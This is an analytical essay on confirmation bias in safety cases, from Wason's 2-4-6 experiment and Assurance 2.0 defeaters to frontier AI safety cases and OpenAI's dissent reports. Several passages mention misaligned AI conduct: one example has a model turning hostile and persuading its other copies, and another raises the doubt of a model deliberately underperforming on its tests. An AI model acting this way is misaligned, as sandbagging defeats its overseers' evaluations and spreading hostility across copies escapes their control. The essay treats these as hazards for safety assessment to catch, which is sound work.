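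Even a thorough analysis at the start will miss hazards that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial in which a model designed for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring, then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked the Hugging Face break-in to the company's own tests.

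## Confirmation bias and the methods meant to counter it

A team that misses a hazard at first can still find it later if someone keeps asking how the system could hurt people. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust evidence for what one already believes, makes the team less likely to find it.

In a famous demonstration published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to work out the rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set fitted. A typical mistake was to guess that the numbers had to go up by two, try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and announce the guess as the answer when both fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because that set fits the rule but not the guess. Only six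 people found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

Trying examples that fit a guess can sometimes show that the guess is wrong. If the rule had been "even numbers going up by two", someone with the same guess might have tried 3, 5, 7 and learned that those numbers broke the rule. Wason chose a rule broader than the obvious guesses, so examples that fitted a guess would almost never contradict it. Safety testers can have the same problem. Suppose they believe that a model refuses dangerous requests, and it refuses 300 bluntly worded ones. The refusals fit their belief, but they also fit the theory that the model refuses anything containing the word "bomb". To tell which is right, the testers need to make a dangerous request in innocent words.

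### The charge against templates

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Hawkins lists confirmation bias among the main problems that Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sees in the approach. Applied to templates, the charge has four premises:

1. The author's job is to argue that the system is safe.
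2. People who look for support tend to find it and then stop looking.
3. A template tells them which support to look for.
4. Reviewers who use the same template miss the same gaps.

Under Leveson's definition, a safety case author's job is to argue for safety. Wason's experiment only indirectly supports the claim that people stop looking too soon, because his participants had nothing to gain from one rule over another, whereas a safety case author may have a launch date to meet. A template could make stopping more tempting because the argument looks finished once every branch ends in evidence. But it can also counter the bias by including the claim that the hazard list is complete, so that an author has to ask whether it is, even if they would rather not.

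The danger from shared gaps is easier to estimate. Suppose an author and a reviewer each overlook one hazard in ten. If their oversights are independent, one hazard in 100 gets past both. If half of each person's oversights come from gaps in a template they share, about one hazard in 19 gets past both. The arithmetic is the same as for the two reactor channels with a shared cause of failure.

Researchers could test directly whether templates make confirmation bias worse by giving two groups of engineers the same system, with hazards the researchers already knew about. One group would use a template, the other would start from scratch, and the researchers would count the hazards each group missed. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports an experiment on the related question of whether the notation affects the structure of the argument. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience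 with Assurance Case Preparation*, cites that work as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. Engineers can use GSN without a template, so even stronger evidence about GSN wouldn't settle whether templates make the bias worse.

MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a separate danger, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe. Templates could help by reducing writing time, provided the company doesn't use the time saved to write longer safety cases.

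### Replies to Leveson

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends safety cases but accepts much of what Leveson says about bias. Wilkinson had worked on Britain's offshore regime and later led the development of Australia's offshore regulator. Wilkinson mainly disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for it and thought North Sea figures contradicted it. But these figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the British regime did, so they can't show whether safety cases reduced accidents.

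Wilkinson also observes that prescriptive rules have the same basic difficulty, since it is hard to prove that a company following them will be safe. Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is rigorous challenge by a well-qualified regulator. This is a good answer for a North Sea platform, but it is less useful where a company approves its own safety cases, as Aurora does, or where the regulator's staff learned what to look for from the same template as the author.

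Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective. That is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it is not evidence that safety cases work.

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list reports seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. Some companies present the same case for the same equipment in civil aviation proceedings and in safety case proceedings, and the contributor asks why the two should differ. This counts against the idea that safety cases are more prone to bias than other methods, but it doesn't show that either kind of assessment is free of bias. The contributor does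 see a bias in how the IEC 61508 standard treats reused software, which engineers can classify as "proven in use" under requirements the contributor considers weak.

In the most practical reply, Hawkins argues that engineers writing a good safety case also have to ask why the system may be unsafe, and that they can do this without a new notation. If so, arguing only for safety is a habit that companies could drop. But existing notations also let an author leave the question out, so someone has to insist on it.

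### Greenblatt's objection

AI safety researchers have had much the same argument. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe. He would prefer that companies report the risks they find.

Joshua Clymer, who led the example safety case for safeguards against misuse, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. By considering what a comprehensive case would need, Clymer noticed faults too rare for tests to reveal but common enough to appear in use. In Clymer's example, a model very occasionally becomes hostile to people, then sends all its other copies the argument that persuaded it. Testing one copy at a time would probably miss this.

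Both views rest on personal judgement rather than data, and both could be right. Clymer was working out what a convincing case would require, whereas Greenblatt is worried about the people who have to produce one. They nearly agree on policy, since Clymer thinks risk reports are a better near-term aim. But renaming the document may not change much, because Anthropic still argues through numbered claims in its Risk Report, and its writers could look for support for them just as selectively.

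In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt also worries that some researchers may be building tests that would go into a safety case if the model passed but wouldn't change anyone's actions if it failed. The value of a passed test depends on what the company would have done if the model had failed.

### What ten passed tests are worth

Suppose 95% of safe systems pass a test, but so do 80% of unsafe ones. If a reviewer initially gives a system a 50% chance of being safe, learning that it passed should raise that probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

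If the system passes ten such tests and the results are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80. Ten passes multiply them by about 5.6, which brings the probability to about 85%. But if all ten tests share one weakness, so that any system that passes one will pass the rest, the probability stays at 54% after the first pass. A GSN diagram could show the same ten circles of evidence in both cases.

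| What the reviewer learns | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| It passed one test | 54% |
| It passed ten independent tests | 85% |
| It passed ten tests with one shared weakness | 54% |
| It passed nine independent tests and failed one | 54% |
| It passed nine independent tests (the author left out the failure) | 82% |
| It passed one test that 95% of safe systems but only 10% of unsafe ones pass | 90% |

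A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass here. Unsafe systems fail four times as often as safe ones, so one failure cancels out about eight passes. An author who omits the failure therefore badly misleads the reviewer, and can do so unintentionally. The team might examine the failed test closely, find a flaw in its design and discard it, without examining the nine passed tests as closely.

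Greenblatt's worry is an extreme version of this. If a company replaces every failed test with another until it has ten passes, both safe and unsafe systems will end up with ten, so the reviewer should stay at 50%.

Adding more tests of the same kind is also an inefficient way to become confident that a system is safe. One test that few unsafe systems can pass is better evidence than ten that most of them can pass. Designing such a discriminating test requires thinking about what an unsafe system would do, which an author looking for support is likely to neglect.

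### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, make this comparison part of writing the safety case. Evidence has to distinguish a claim from its opposite, which they call the counterclaim. They suggest several ways to measure how well it does so, including one by the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim. If *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim, the measure is:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

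The result is near zero for weak evidence, positive for strong evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. A pass on the first test above scores 0.09, a failure scores −0.6, and a pass on the test that only 10% of unsafe systems pass scores 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby don't want engineers to calculate these figures in most cases. They think people can judge evidence better just by asking whether each probability is low, medium or high.

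A test oracle decides whether software has passed a test. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an engineer offers as evidence for an oracle that it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle could have performed just as well on the old version whether or not it can judge the new requirements. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby score the evidence at zero. Anyone who copies test results from an old safety case into a new one should expect to be asked whether the requirements have changed.

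Assurance 2.0 also sets a stricter standard for reasoning, under which true sub-claims should guarantee that the claim above them is true. An argument that goes through the hazards one by one therefore needs evidence that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, while gaps remain during development, software could insert a claim meaning "something missing here" and leave it visibly unsupported.

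Authors then look for defeaters, both rebutting ones (the claim is false) and undercutting ones (the support for it is inadequate). They can also write a "countercase", a whole argument that the system is not safe. In later work, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise authors to record each defeater and how they resolved it, so that reviewers can follow the reasoning and nobody has to repeat it. They want this to continue throughout development because outside reviewers, though a good defence against bias, tend to be involved only occasionally and mostly near the end.

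It is hard to know when to stop looking for doubts. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an author can stop after dealing with every identified doubt and consciously accepting those that remain, provided no credible doubt is left that would change the conclusion. They acknowledge that a case fails this test if there may be doubts nobody knows about. But authors can't check for doubts nobody has identified, and biased authors are the most likely to feel sure that none exist.

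Assurance 2.0 itself relies on templates. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend standard forms for the five permitted types of argument step, each with the conditions that would justify it. These forms structure the reasoning but leave the hazards and evidence to people who know the system. For example, an author who divides a claim by hazard has to show that the division is complete, but the form does not identify the hazards.

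### Asking engineers what could be wrong

The experience of the software company BlackBerry QNX provides some evidence that looking for doubts works. According to Hobbs, who worked there, the company wrote six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which led to certificates. Each used GSN to satisfy auditors and a second, probabilistic notation to convince the company's own safety engineers. For the 2018 certification, the company kept GSN but asked its engineers to record every reason they could think of to doubt the system's safety, and then tried to eliminate each one.

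The engineers eliminated most of the doubts, but the exercise uncovered more than twenty real problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were easy to fix, but others took longer, and the company submitted thirteen requests to its certification body for permission to correct problems over time.

One of the problems involved a rule that programmers run an automated check on each code change and publish the results before colleagues reviewed it. In earlier years, the safety team had asked programmers whether they followed this rule. They said they did, and a random audit supported this. In 2018, the team asked whether anyone could think of a time when they had *not* followed it. Some programmers said that when reviewers sent a change back for more work, its author didn't always publish new results. They had been uneasy about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to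 report.

The exercise also showed that the company didn't always send customers its list of safety-related bugs on time, and that its tests using deliberately introduced faults didn't fully represent the random errors that occur in real use. Hobbs points out that an ordinary audit could have found all of these problems, but none had.

This is one company's account of its own product, with no control group. The software and the staff may have changed after 2016, and people may have tried harder because the method was new. Still, the team had already examined the product six times using the old method, so another review alone is unlikely to explain the twenty problems. The results support the view that the question matters more than the diagram, because the company used GSN before and after the change. They don't show how many problems the team still missed when using the new question.

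### Doubting the cyber inability template

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. They took a seven-component fragment of the argument and asked how confident a developer would have to be in each component to be 95% confident in the overall claim.

If a safety argument has seven components, 95% confidence in the whole argument requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. Two methods give this result. The first adds up the doubts, so a total doubt of 5% allows each component a doubt of about 0.7%. The second multiplies the confidences, and seven components at 99.3% give about 95%.

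Barrett and colleagues think developers would find 99.3% very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and they expect the full argument to be harder still. The figures apply to an argument that needs all seven of its components to be true. Several different arguments for the same claim might do better if they didn't share a weakness.

A developer also needs a source for the confidence figures. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates over several rounds, with language models as the experts. They value this method because another team can repeat it, but a repeatable estimate can still be consistently wrong. If the models were all trained on much the same text, they could share the same errors, and agreement among ten of them could be like the ten tests with one shared weakness. The method is also awkwardly circular,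 because it uses language models to judge how dangerous a language model is.

Barrett and colleagues found that confidence was difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so could improve the safety case. They propose ranking defeaters by four factors: how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. This ranking is a sensible use of limited time, but a company in a hurry could use the last factor to keep postponing a doubt that would take a lot of work to resolve, such as whether the model deliberately did badly on its tests.

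They also recommend giving people outside the company the explicit goal of finding flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Outsiders are useful partly because they are less likely to share the author's reasons to stop looking.

### Catalogues of doubts

Finding defeaters depends heavily on the imagination of whoever is looking. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to make the search more systematic. They searched papers published between 2004 and 2024 for safety arguments that came with defeaters, but many papers contained part of an assurance case and no defeaters. Their final set, which included their own work on small drones, had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently, and the team then agreed on seven broad categories.

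One category covers logical fallacies and reuses the classification by Greenwell and colleagues. Another covers assumptions that fail where people use the system. For example, the claim that a drone's battery will last the mission could fail because the pilot misjudges the length of the flight or because wind drains the battery faster than expected. A third covers flawed evidence, such as a wind-prediction model whose training data left out the effect of tall buildings.

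Gohar and colleagues tried the taxonomy on an assurance case for authorising drone flights. They were developing that case themselves and had supplied some of the original defeaters, so this is a weak test of whether the categories suit other people's systems.

*Defeater Cards*, by largely the same team, covers how engineers record a doubt. It reviews 46 papers, derives 16 criteria and groups them under who, what, when, where, why and how. A card should record who raised the doubt, what expertise they had, which version of the system it concerned, the reason for any dismissal, what risk remains, and what would justify revisiting it.

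The entry for who raised the doubt could be especially useful against confirmation bias. If all 40 cards for a medical device came from its software team, a reviewer would know to ask a nurse. Keeping dismissed doubts matters too, because the reason for dismissing one can stop being true. Two case studies demonstrated the cards, but studies with users were left for later, so it is not yet clear whether the cards help people find more problems or only describe them more neatly.

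### Doubts from language models

Language models can generate many defeaters, which leaves people to decide which are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied 171 defeaters that a model had generated in earlier work by Viger and colleagues. The defeaters were for two industrial assurance cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam.

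Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on three points: what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay, and why it mattered. One of the better defeaters was that the CERN case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect lost beam. It scored 2 each for what and where, but 1 for why.

The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 and was lowest for why the cruise-control defeaters mattered. There, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), but both gave high scores so often that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance.

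Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to score defeaters, using the ones the experts had agreed on. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would mean it always matched the human scores. The software could save experts time on clear cases. But it doesn't resolve their disagreements, and two experts who give a defeater the same score may both be wrong about whether it points to a real fault. A better measure would be how many of the 171 defeaters led engineers to change the system or its safety case.

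The scoring could also undervalue doubts about branches missing from the assurance case. The software scores a defeater's relevance partly by how closely its wording resembles the text of the case, and human reviewers gave low marks to defeaters that didn't identify a specific claim. For the shopping assistant, the most important objection was that nobody had considered unauthorised purchases, but the diagram contained no claim about purchases for it to resemble.

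### When a list of doubts becomes a template

A standard list of defeaters can have the same faults as a standard list of hazards. Gohar and colleagues warn that relying on published work may reinforce familiar types of defeater and overlook new risks. A reviewer who has checked all seven categories has an obvious place to stop, as does an author once all branches of the argument end in evidence. If the author has already used the same list, the reviewer may add very little.

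Lists are still useful for raising doubts about what is already in the argument. The category for failed assumptions should have led the shop's team to question the copied statement that customers read the assistant's answers before acting on them. Hazards that the argument omits are harder to find with a list. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's view that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis, and the case of the unauthorised purchases is consistent with this.

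QNX's question, whether anyone could think of a time when programmers had broken a rule, could also be reused for any rule and any product. But only someone who knew the work could answer it, and they couldn't pick the answer from a list. That makes the question safer to reuse than a ready-made set of doubts, which an author can reject one by one without talking to anyone.

### OpenAI's dissent report

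Asking for doubts works only if people feel able to voice them. OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training make voicing doubts a colleague's job. That colleague checks the training team's safety documentation for flaws and writes a "dissent report", which must also give an independent assessment of the risk.

The independent assessment is a useful addition to a list of flaws. If the training team puts the chance of a serious incident at one in 10,000 and the dissenter puts it at one in 100, the leaders can see that there is a major disagreement to resolve. A list of six flaws alone might leave them thinking the team only had minor fixes to make.

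However, the dissenter works for the same company and may share the training team's assumptions, so the dissent report can't replace the outside challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommend. The guidelines also make the senior leaders in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety documentation and for the response to any incident. Those leaders should want a thorough dissent report because they fear an incident, but a leader whose performance review depends partly on the documentation may not welcome a report that finds the documentation seriously flawed.

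In their letter of October 2026, Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said staff had previously been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Employees could become more cautious without knowing which side is right. A worried dissenter could still meet the requirement by listing several small flaws and leaving out the one that would stop the run.
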